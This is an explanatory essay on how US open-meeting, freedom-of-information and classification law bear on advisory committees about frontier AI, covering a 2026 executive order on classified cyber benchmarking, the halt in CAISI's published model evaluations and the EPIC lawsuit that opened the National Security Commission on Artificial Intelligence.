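# Classified evidence and security clearances in public advisory committees on AI

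## What makes an advisory committee public and information classified?

An advisory committee is a panel that a government sets up or uses to get advice from people outside government. Officials use these panels when most of the knowledge they need is held elsewhere, and much of the knowledge about artificial intelligence is held by a few companies and university departments. In the United States, a 1972 law requires most of these panels to meet in public and open their papers for inspection. Separate rules, dating back to 1940, let officials keep information secret if its release would damage national security.

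The rules on public meetings and classified information now conflict over AI. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, provides for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before releasing them to other organisations. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), agencies will use a classified benchmarking process to determine which models meet the threshold for review. Outside experts whom the government consulted about the dangers of those models would want to see the results, but under the 1972 law, anyone who attended their meeting might be able to see them too.

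### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 is now chapter 10 of title 5 of the United States Code. It applies to any committee, commission, council, task force or similar group, whatever its name, that a statute, the President or an agency establishes or uses to get advice for the executive branch. The U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023) reprints the list of panels that President Biden renewed in September 2023, which includes the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) and the Invasive Species Advisory Committee.

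A committee may not meet until its charter is on file. The charter sets out the committee's objectives, the official it reports to, its duties, its likely cost and how often it expects to meet. Most committees expire after two years unless the President or the agency renews them, though Congress can set a different term for a committee it creates.

A federal officer must call each meeting of a FACA committee or approve it in advance, and must also approve the agenda unless the committee is a presidential one. The officer chairs or attends the meeting, which cannot continue without them, and may adjourn it if they think the public interest requires it. FACA committees give independent advice but have little control over when they meet, and the government alone makes the decisions that follow from their advice.

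Meetings are open to the public and announced beforehand in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Anyone interested may attend, speak or file a statement, subject to reasonable rules. The committee keeps detailed minutes of who attended, what they discussed and what they concluded, and the chair certifies that the minutes are accurate.

An advisory committee's papers must be available for public inspection and copying in one place for as long as the committee exists. These include drafts, working papers, studies and agendas as well as final reports. They also include documents that other people gave to the committee, which is the part of the rule that matters most for a company submitting test results.

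The last basic duty concerns membership, which must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work the committee has to do, with safeguards against undue influence by special interests or by whoever appoints the members. Congress wrote this as an instruction to itself for bills that create committees, and told the President and agency heads to follow it so far as it applies. This wording is looser than the flat requirement of open meetings.

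FACA allows some secrecy. The President can waive public notice for national security reasons, and the President or the agency head can close all or part of a meeting by giving written reasons. The committee must still keep minutes of a closed session, and its papers must pass a separate test before an agency can withhold them. When a presidential committee submits a public report, the President has a year to tell Congress what the administration will do about the recommendations or why it will do nothing. The U.S. Code applies that duty only to public reports, so the President does not seem to have to report to Congress on a recommendation that appears only in a classified document.

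### Panels outside the Act

FACA does not cover some panels, including those made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal officers and employees. Adding a single outside professor as a member for a few days a month is enough to bring such a panel under the Act.

The Act also does not apply to committees that the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve establishes or uses. Since 2010, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence has had a narrower exemption, which applies only if the Director determines that a particular committee cannot comply for reasons of national security. The National Security Agency (NSA), which has a leading role in the new AI benchmarking, has no such exemption, and neither does its parent department, the Department of Defense. Congress can still exempt an individual committee in the statute that creates it.

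Committees of the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government under a congressional charter, follow their own, lighter rules. An agency may not use an Academy committee's advice if officials managed or controlled the committee. The Academy must publish the members' names and short biographies and let the public comment on them. Sessions at which the committee gathers information from outsiders are open unless they would disclose information that the Freedom of Information Act protects. Members may deliberate in private if the Academy publishes a brief summary afterwards. If the final report contains protected information, the Academy must publish an abbreviated version without it. FACA does not require this of ordinary committees, where it is needed at least as much.

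### How information becomes classified

Unlike FACA, which Congress wrote, most of the law on classified information comes from presidents. Kosar (2009), in *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, traces that law back through a series of executive orders to one that Franklin Roosevelt issued in 1940. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* raises the possibility that Congress might want to re-examine leaving so much to the executive branch.

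Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, still appeared to govern classification at the beginning of December 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives unit that supervises the classification system, named it as the source of the rules in August 2026, in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). ISOO's later notices, the latest dated 4 November, mention no successor. This doesn't prove that the order was still in force, but it would be odd for ISOO not to mention a replacement.

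In the preamble to the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), Obama accepted that democratic principles require the government to inform people of its activities. The order then sets four conditions, and information becomes classified only if it meets all of them:

- An official with "original classification authority" makes the decision. That means the President, the Vice President, the head of an agency or other designated official, or someone to whom one of them has delegated the power.
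- The government owns the information, controls it, produced it or had somebody produce it.
- The information falls into one of the order's listed categories, which include intelligence activities, scientific matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure.
- The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

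Where there is significant doubt about the need to classify, the official is supposed to leave the information unclassified.

Information is Confidential if its release could be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. People without original classification authority can still produce classified documents, because anyone who copies, paraphrases or summarises classified material has to carry its marking over to the new document. So a committee member's notes on a Secret briefing are normally Secret too.

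Wrong classification markings are hard to correct quickly. An official can challenge a marking, and a member of the public can request a declassification review. Final appeals in both cases go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose rulings bind the whole government unless the President overturns them. ISOO counted more than 1,200 appeals pending there in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed its own deadline. A two-year committee could easily expire before it got an answer.

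### Secrets with rules of their own

Some classified information has protections beyond those of its classification level. Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is material derived from intelligence sources and methods, and agencies divide it into compartments. Even a person with a Top Secret clearance needs separate approval for each compartment, and must sign a further agreement and read the material in a specially secured room.

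Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, without anyone having to decide to classify it. This category, established by the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, covers information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, and about the production of the nuclear material that goes into them. The Department of Energy takes the view that even information a private person works out without government help is Restricted Data, so the second of the four conditions above does not exempt it.

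Controlled unclassified information is not classified, but a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect it. Common examples are export-controlled technical data and companies' proprietary information. It falls under a separate order, Executive Order 13556, which ISOO (2026) was still applying in September. Readers do not need a clearance, but they do need a lawful government purpose for seeing it. An agency cannot refuse a public request for the information solely because of the marking. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026) describes legislation the Pentagon has proposed to change this by letting the defense secretary withhold such information.

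### Why a clearance is not enough

A security clearance is an agency's conclusion, after an investigation, that a person may be given secrets up to a certain level, such as Top Secret. It doesn't give access to everything at that level, though people outside government often speak as if it did. To see a particular secret, a person must be eligible, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know the information, according to the summary on The IT Law Wiki. Need to know depends on the person's task, so it can change from one week to the next while the clearance stays the same.

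An engineer who holds a Top Secret clearance for work on missile guidance and then joins a panel on AI does not gain a right to see the NSA's benchmark results. If the panel's work requires the results, the officials who control them can find that she has a need to know. If they think only the cybersecurity subgroup requires them, she is excluded along with the members who have no clearance. The agency under study may therefore have a large say in what its advisers read, even after they have all passed the background check. The order allows waivers of the need-to-know rule for historical researchers and for former presidents and their senior appointees, but these do not help a serving adviser.

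### Where the two sets of rules meet

FACA makes committee papers public, but only "subject to section 552", the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). FOIA gives anyone the right to request federal records and lists nine exemptions under which an agency can refuse. Four of them matter for a panel on AI.

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. Exemption 3 covers information that some other statute protects, such as Restricted Data. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a company or another outside source. Exemption 5 covers internal government documents that an agency could withhold from an opponent in a lawsuit, chiefly advice and drafts that officials wrote before reaching a decision.

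Exemption 1 gives presidents more influence over committees than FACA itself suggests. It follows whatever executive order is in force, so a president who rewrites the order also changes which committee papers the public can see, without a vote in Congress. Statutory protection is steadier and can last for decades. Bublé (2026), in *9th Circ. Says Congress Kept NSA Report Outside FOIA*, reported that an appeals court had upheld the NSA's refusal to release a report on the USS Liberty that was nearly six decades old.

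FOIA's Exemption 5 mostly leaves in place a committee's duty to publish drafts. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 1988 that the exemption does not generally apply to papers that a committee writes or that others write for it, though it does protect privileged documents that an agency gives the committee. Under FACA, an agency official, not the committee's chair, makes the initial decision in each case about how FOIA applies to the committee's records.

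### One test result and its readers

Suppose a laboratory tests an unreleased model on breaking into computer networks and writes a short report: the model succeeded in 40 attempts out of 100. While the report sits in the laboratory's files, the laboratory decides who reads it. The government did not produce the information, does not own it and has no control over it, so in the ordinary case no official can classify it. (Had the test drawn out details of a nuclear weapon's design, the Energy Department would regard the report as Restricted Data already.)

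The laboratory then sends the report to a FACA committee without conditions. Because the report is now a document made available to the committee, anyone can inspect it, including competitors and foreign governments.

Most laboratories would ask for confidentiality before giving the government a report. FOIA's Exemption 4 would then probably apply, since the Supreme Court held in 2019 that it protects commercial information that the owner keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. Every committee member could read the report without a clearance. The public would get a copy with the protected passages blacked out, because FOIA requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from those passages.

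Now the NSA runs the same model through the process that the White House ordered in June 2026, compares the result with the classified threshold, and an authorised official marks the assessment Secret. The government produced this document, so it meets the second condition of the White House order of 2009. Exemption 1 keeps the assessment from the public. Inside the committee, only members with at least a Secret clearance, a signed agreement and a need to know may read it. If the NSA adds a paragraph about a foreign government's hacking tools, drawn from intercepted messages, that paragraph may be SCI, in which case some of the cleared members will not be allowed to read it.

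An uncleared member can still read in the laboratory's report that the model succeeded 40 times in 100, and may be free to discuss that result in public. But the statement that 40 is above the threshold is classified. If a cleared member writes that statement into the committee's draft, the draft is classified until someone removes the statement.

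## Which evidence about frontier AI is secret, and who decides?

The laboratory's report and the NSA's assessment in that example concerned the same model, but a company controlled the report and a government agency controlled the assessment. Control also varies across the other evidence that a panel on frontier AI would want, which the table sorts into four kinds.

| Kind of evidence | Who makes it secret | Authority | Who can lift the restriction |
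|---|---|---|---|
| Classified information, such as an NSA score for an unreleased model | An official with original classification authority | Executive Order 13526 | That official, a successor or a superior; the appeals panel; the President |
| Restricted Data, such as a correct answer about bomb design | Nobody: the law applies as soon as the information exists | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | The Department of Energy, jointly with the Defense Department where the information mainly concerns the military use of weapons |
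| Trade secrets, such as a training method | The company | Trade secret law and contracts; FOIA Exemption 4 once the government has a copy | The company |
| Findings that could help an attacker, such as a way round a model's safeguards | Whoever made the finding, often with the developer | No general law; contracts, agency policy or professional custom | The same people |

An official who classifies a test score must also set a date or event for its release, normally within ten years and at most 25. That is a long time in AI. In April 2026 the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was about eight months behind the leading models.

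Trade secrets are easier for a panel to obtain, because the company can consent to disclosure at any time. A federal employee who discloses them without that consent may be committing a crime.

The rules are least settled for findings that could help an attacker. One example is a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards. The developer will usually want to fix the weakness before anyone describes it in public, but a panel may need the description to judge how serious the weakness was. Biologists faced a similar problem with two influenza papers in 2011 and 2012. If an NSA tester finds the jailbreak, an official may classify it, but if the company's own staff find it, the company decides whether to disclose it.

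Testers also withhold some material to protect the test. In October 2026, Scale AI, a data company, released a chemistry benchmark built with the Commerce Department's centre. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, a Scale executive said the data had to be held out because models learn the answers to widely distributed tests. A panel could safely read such questions in a closed session, but putting them in a public docket would spoil the benchmark.

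### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, called for a system for reviewing models before release. Section 3 gave the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of Defense (acting through the Director of the NSA) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to set it up. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the Commerce Department, among others. Commerce houses the government's civilian AI testers, who therefore had a consulting role in a system that security agencies would run.

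The officials' first task was to develop a classified benchmarking process, a standard set of tests whose details are secret, to measure what models can do in cyber operations. The process does not cover biological weapons or models that escape their developers' control.

Officials also had to determine the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", which the order does not define or quantify. The order leaves "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA, after consultation with other officials. The phrase could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether each model meets it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both, and objects to the same official setting the standard and applying it with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The Federation wants the Defense Department to bring in federally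 funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for funding.

Agencies are to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". In a letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), Ted Budd, a Republican senator, took this to mean that the NSA Director decides when sharing is appropriate. An outside expert might get the results this way, but would still need a clearance to read any that are classified. Section 3 does not mention advisory committees or publication.

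The officials then had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. This limited release may come well before the public gets the model. Agencies must accept confidentiality, security and nondisclosure terms while they have access. A review therefore produces secret evidence of two kinds, the company's information about its model and the government's assessment of it.

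Section 3 does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

A developer that saw what happened to Anthropic might well think it safer to volunteer than to decline. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to make Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody. The department gave no public reason at first, and later described the problem as a narrow jailbreak. It lifted the last controls on 30 June, after 18 days of private negotiation. This account of the events comes from a letter that five Democratic senators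 sent to the administration on 3 August 2026.

### The framework that officials did not publish

The White House announced on 3 August that its AI framework was complete. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified and the framework itself was not, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August, officials told a handful of companies at a briefing that the administration would not release the framework publicly, people familiar with the meeting told Semafor. The officials also promised a public event to promote it later that month.

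The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons. The framework doesn't fit any row of the table because it is an unclassified government document that officials have chosen not to publish. An agency that refused a FOIA request for it would have to cite an exemption. Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over the framework by early September.

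With no official explanation for the secrecy, the nearest thing to a defence came from a Semafor columnist. *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* presents the reviews mainly as a way to give the government a head start in understanding new models. That could help with cyber attack and defence, work the government would want to keep private anyway. This is a good reason to classify the test results, but a much weaker one for hiding the rules on how a company applies, how long the review takes and who counts as a trusted partner. The columnist concedes that keeping the whole process secret does not inspire confidence.

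In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, Michelle De Mooy (2026) accepts that some technical detail should be classified, and bases her main argument on export controls. For decades the government published the key length at which encryption software became subject to controls, but classified its methods for assessing the software. She thinks officials could do the same for frontier AI by publishing the categories of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence, and yearly figures on how many models they reviewed and with what outcome. An exact cyber threshold might be harder to publish than a key length, because an adversary could learn from it what the NSA considers dangerous. The yearly figures would carry much less of that risk.

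Other critics worried about competition. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew little about. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor the scheme was a "de facto licensing regime".

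The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or even disclose that one had taken place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did disclose that his company had submitted its Astra model. On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists wrote that there were still no public criteria for trusted partners, so the framework had probably not been published by then. Trump agreed a voluntary safety pact with leading AI companies in September and set up the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, in October. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) found that his administration had not said how it would monitor the pact.

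### What CAISSI published, and what it stopped publishing

CAISI, a centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was the main source of public test results from the US government. When it was called the AI Safety Institute, it published joint pre-release tests with its British counterpart, according to NIST's lists. After the Trump administration renamed it in 2025, it evaluated several Chinese models and issued guides to measuring AI systems. It had no general duty to publish. The Congressional Research Service noted that the centre's agreements for early access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

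In June 2026, about a week after Trump signed the order, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The Wall Street Journal reported this, citing people familiar with the matter, in an article that also ran in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Testing continued inside the government, and in July two sources told Transformer, an AI policy publication, that the centre was carrying on its tests and research as before.

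The halt was either partial or temporary. On 17 July, CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. The testers had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

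These results closely resemble the kind of evidence the order classifies, but the government published them online seven weeks after Trump signed the order. They included an average for American models whose safeguards the testers had switched off. Whether a cyber test is secret therefore depends on its subject matter, which agency runs it, and what senior officials allow that agency to release.

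The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That is too broad, because NIST's online news list in mid-November included a CAISSI guide on preparing for incidents during training and testing. The claim seems to be right for evaluations of particular models, since NIST's lists include none later than that of Kimi K3. However, the mid-November list also omits the GLM-5.2 assessment, so an evaluation's absence from that list is weak evidence that it wasn't published.

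Members of Congress from both parties asked about these decisions. Budd wrote on 30 June to ask the administration to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". The five Democratic senators sent nine questions on 3 August and asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They asked what standards the administration uses to restrict a model, which officials decide, and how a company can appeal. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, and under what legal authority, which an advisory panel would need to know before it could plan its work.

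Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August. He asked why officials had blocked the centre's reports and whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda. According to Khanna, the centre had stopped publishing results on that subject, although under the administration's 2025 AI plan it was supposed to study the question and publish as appropriate. In the same month, Senator Jim Banks's office announced in *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026) that Banks, a Republican, had sent the Treasury Secretary questions about models that companies had not yet released. None of these letters could compel a reply, though a committee subpoena could.

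NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns the centre to lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security. Officials who stop it from publishing one are giving an administrative instruction, which they can withdraw in a day without any declassification procedure. But the classification appeals panel has no role when a document is not classified, so an outsider can do little except file a FOIA request. Agencies could resist the request by claiming that a draft evaluation is part of their internal deliberations.

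### How nuclear secrecy law reaches AI tests

Tests of what a model knows about nuclear weapons come under the Atomic Energy Act. If a tester asks a model how to solve a problem in bomb design and the model answers correctly, the answer may be Restricted Data. The question may be too, if it reveals which problems matter to a designer. The tester's grade is also sensitive, because a tester who knows the real design confirms the answer by marking it correct. For much the same reason, the Energy Department tells people with access to nuclear secrets not to comment on the accuracy of weapons information in the press.

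Classification makes it hard for a company to test its own model. Uncleared employees can ask the model questions but cannot tell whether its answers are right, and the government scientists who know are not allowed to explain.

In August 2025, Anthropic described a partial solution in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* and an accompanying technical account. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the US nuclear stockpile, had been testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment since 2024. NNSA experts then drew up a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. They wrote the list in a form that Anthropic's staff were allowed to read. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts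 conversations into the two groups. The company reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests on artificial conversations and began using the classifier on Claude's traffic.

The NNSA's experts turned what they knew into a tool that uncleared engineers could build and check. A public panel could ask how often the classifier makes mistakes and discuss the answer openly. But Anthropic did not publish what the NNSA's testers found, so the panel could not learn from the company's account whether Claude had contained dangerous information. The account is also Anthropic's own, and the 96% result on artificial conversations doesn't measure how well the classifier works on real users who are trying to disguise their purpose.

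### Could the government classify AI research itself?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said in late 2024 that Biden administration officials had told him they could classify areas of the mathematics behind AI, as earlier governments had done with parts of nuclear physics. He was recalling a private meeting, and the administration issued no such order before it left office.

A president could not classify much frontier AI research under the present rules. Research that a company pays for and carries out itself falls outside Executive Order 13526, because the government neither owns nor controls it. The order defines control as an agency's power over information that the agency originated, so lending a model to the NSA for 30 days does not seem to make the model eligible for classification. Officials also may not classify basic scientific research unless it is clearly related to national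 security. They can classify AI research that the government commissions, and contracts are the simplest way for secret work on AI to grow.

Congress could go further and make some private AI work secret from the start, with the Atomic Energy Act as the precedent. Someone who wanted such a law could argue that a method for training models to break into networks is as dangerous to publish as a weapon design, and that it would already be online by the time an official classified it. But few people outside the weapons programme need to know how a bomb works, whereas a method that makes a model better at hacking probably makes it better at ordinary programming too. A secrecy law broad enough to cover the dangerous work would also cover a lot of commercial software and university teaching.

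Such a law would also have to survive the First Amendment, which makes it very hard for the government to stop a publication in advance. The closest test came in 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court ruled on whether the Atomic Energy Act can stop a private author from publishing work based on public sources. Twenty years later, an appeals court panel held in *Bernstein v. United States* that encryption source code is protected speech, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. Neither case settles whether the government could block a paper on training methods. It is even less clear whether the First Amendment protects a model's weights,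 the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, because no human author wrote them and no reader can make sense of them.

The government already has narrower powers over private work. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, it can forbid an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application if disclosure might harm national security, though a laboratory can avoid this by not applying for a patent. Export controls proved much stronger in June 2026, when they took two of Anthropic's models offline within hours, but these controls generally do not apply to research that is already published.

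No American secrecy law would bind a Chinese laboratory such as Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download in June 2026. CAISI found that the model had cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only four months before GLM-5.2.

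## Which AI advisory bodies have to work in the open?

A panel that advises the US government on frontier AI may have to publish most of what it reads or almost none of it, depending less on how sensitive the evidence is than on a few words in the statute or order that created the panel. The fullest test of this so far is a lawsuit over the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which met in private for more than a year until a federal judge ordered it to open its meetings.

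### A commission behind closed doors

Congress created NSCAI in a defence act of August 2018 and asked it what the country needed to do about AI for national security. The Defense and Commerce secretaries appointed three of the 15 commissioners, and senior members of six congressional committees appointed the rest. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission.

Congress called the commission an "independent establishment" in the executive branch and "a temporary organization", and made the commissioners federal employees for as long as it lasted. These details later mattered in court. Congress also required the commission to publish its reports, though they could include a classified annex. The statute did not mention meetings, and the commissioners held theirs in private.

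The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked the Defense Department for the records of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in February 2019, and asked the commission itself in September. It also wanted advance notice of meetings and the right to attend. Neither body had released any records by 27 September, when EPIC sued. By then the commission had held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings without publishing a notice, an agenda or any minutes, according to EPIC's complaint, as summarised in Judge Trevor McFadden's first ruling on the case (*Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). EPIC counted five private meetings of the full commission between March 2019 and January 2020, not including working group meetings.

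Given the subject, some of those briefings were probably classified, but McFadden did not describe any of them that way. In the arguments he recorded, the government's lawyers focused on the definitions of "agency" and "advisory committee", not on the sensitivity of what the commissioners had heard. They had little need to argue about sensitivity, since FACA and FOIA both already allow for classified material. They wanted to keep the commission outside both laws, which would have protected its unclassified work too.

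### Why the Freedom of Information Act applied

FOIA and FACA have different tests for which bodies they cover, and McFadden considered FOIA first. In October 2019 he refused EPIC's request for an emergency order because the group had not shown that waiting would cause it irreparable harm. But the hearing revealed that the commission had no arrangements for answering FOIA requests, so he told both sides to promptly argue whether it needed any.

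McFadden ruled on 3 December 2019 that FOIA applied to NSCAI. FOIA covers agencies, and since 1974 its definition of an agency has included any "establishment in the executive branch". Congress had used the same words to describe NSCAI. In 1990 an appeals court had treated nearly identical wording as decisive in a case about a board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons plants. McFadden also noted that the 2018 act created a second panel, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, and expressly exempted it from FOIA, but included no such exemption for NSCAI.

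The government's lawyers asked the judge not to read the definition literally. They relied on *Soucie v. David*, a 1971 case in which an appeals court asked whether a White House science office had "substantial independent authority". Courts have since used that test to exempt the President's closest advisers from FOIA. The lawyers wanted courts to apply it whenever FOIA might upset the balance of power between Congress and the President, and said that a purely advisory commission would fail it.

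McFadden rejected this for two main reasons. First, judges may interpret a statute to avoid a constitutional problem only when its wording is ambiguous, and he found no ambiguity here. Second, the *Soucie* exception exists to protect the President's daily work, but the government had itself stressed that the President had no control over NSCAI. He found it somewhat ironic that the government's lawyers also denied that the commission had any independent authority. But he conceded that it would be "a much different case" if the commission were in the White House, where the Super Intelligence Force now sits.

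### Why FACA applied as well

After this defeat, the government argued that if NSCAI was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee, because agencies act and committees only advise. Several judges in the same district had written that no body could be both, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had taken a similar view in 1988.

McFadden ruled on 1 June 2020, in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, that NSCAI was an agency under FOIA but not under FACA. FACA uses an older, narrower definition of an agency, which covers bodies with real power of their own, such as the power to make binding decisions or compel testimony. FOIA has used a wider definition since 1974. NSCAI could only study and recommend, so it met the wider definition but not the narrower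 one. None of the earlier decisions had considered a body of that kind, and two of the main ones dated from before the 1974 change or relied on an exclusion that Congress had since rewritten.

The remaining question was whether NSCAI met FACA's own definition of an advisory committee. McFadden thought it fitted "like a glove", since Congress had created NSCAI by statute to give recommendations to the President. In the same act, Congress exempted the Solarium Commission from FACA but not NSCAI. A later act extended NSCAI's life by a year and exempted a panel that advised the agency that runs US spy satellites, but again did not exempt NSCAI.

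The government replied that the act's silence on whether FACA applied to NSCAI could be read either way, because in another 2019 law Congress had stated that FACA applied to a council on antibiotic-resistant bacteria. McFadden called this a fair point but a weak one. The act that created NSCAI exempted several other bodies from FACA and never stated that FACA applied to any body, so he concluded that it applied to NSCAI by default.

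The government's lawyers also argued that FACA and FOIA would conflict in practice. They said the clearest conflict was over drafts, which FACA generally opens to the public and FOIA's Exemption 5 lets agencies withhold. Judge McFadden of the US District Court for the District of Columbia saw no conflict that would excuse the commission from FACA, which incorporates FOIA's exemptions anyway. FACA's additional requirement to keep minutes did not excuse the commission either, and neither did the extra work of complying with both laws. A body could answer requests for old records and keep new ones up to date, and McFadden pointed out that federal prosecutors already follow at least three sets of disclosure rules.

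He did not decide what should happen to the drafts, and the question could matter for a later panel. In 1988, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that Exemption 5 does not generally protect a committee's own papers, partly because it considered a committee not to be an agency. A body that is both, and so falls under FOIA as well as FACA, might be able to withhold drafts that a committee under FACA alone would have to show to anyone who asked.

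As a fallback, the government invoked the exclusion for committees made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. The commissioners were federal employees, but McFadden found that they were neither permanent nor part-time. They were temporary because the organisation that employed them was temporary. Their work was intermittent rather than part-time because they all had other jobs, the full commission met every other month and its working groups met monthly.

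He drew on a 1993 appeals court decision about President Clinton's health care task force. The judges had warned that FACA would be easy to avoid if an agency could appoint ten private citizens as special government employees for two days and then call them officials. This matters for AI panels because agencies often bring in outside experts through short federal appointments. Such an appointment may give an expert access to secrets, but it doesn't take the panel outside FACA.

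FACA does not give members of the public a right to sue, so EPIC needed another law to enforce it. Many plaintiffs rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, but McFadden dismissed EPIC's claims under that act because NSCAI did not meet its narrow definition of an agency. EPIC won under a statute that lets a court order an official to perform a clear legal duty. The court ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available. A plaintiff with a less clear case might not get such an order.

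### What the public got from the rulings

NSCAI held its first public meeting of the full commission on 20 July 2020, seven weeks after the second ruling and 16 months into its work. More public meetings followed, and the commissioners approved their final report on 1 March 2021. Before the ruling, Congress had set a deadline of March 2021, so the duty to work in public did not make the report late.

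The commission had already begun to release records under the FOIA ruling. EPIC lists 14 batches released between January 2020 and February 2021, the first 105 pages long. The April 2020 batch contained materials from the first three private plenaries and a draft of the commission's preliminary report. Later batches included emails from Schmidt and two other commissioners, the heads of Oracle and Amazon Web Services. In May 2020 the commission released a briefing it had received on best practice for advisory commissions.

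Other agencies decided what to do with papers that came from them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence released a presentation called "Artificial Intelligence and Threats" in July 2020. The White House science office released a redacted presentation on AI policy in March 2021, and the National Science Foundation followed a day later. Both 2021 releases came after the commissioners had approved the final report. Even the papers from the first plenary, in March 2019, took more than a year to appear. Readers could use the papers to learn how the commissioners had reached their views, but often too late to argue with those views.

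The commission still blacked out parts of what it released, including the names on an email exchange about European privacy law, and neither ruling made any classified evidence public. The working groups could probably also keep meeting in private. The General Services Administration, which supervises federal advisory committees, generally exempts a subcommittee from open-meeting rules if it reports only to its parent committee. The exemption ends if the parent adopts the subcommittee's recommendations without discussing them itself.

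It is hard to tell whether the public meetings changed the report. EPIC used them to ask for binding limits on the government's use of AI. The commissioners recommended risk assessments, an independent auditor and a larger role for an existing privacy board, but not the limits. They might have recommended the same things without EPIC's comments. Outsiders could at least compare what the commissioners had heard with what they recommended.

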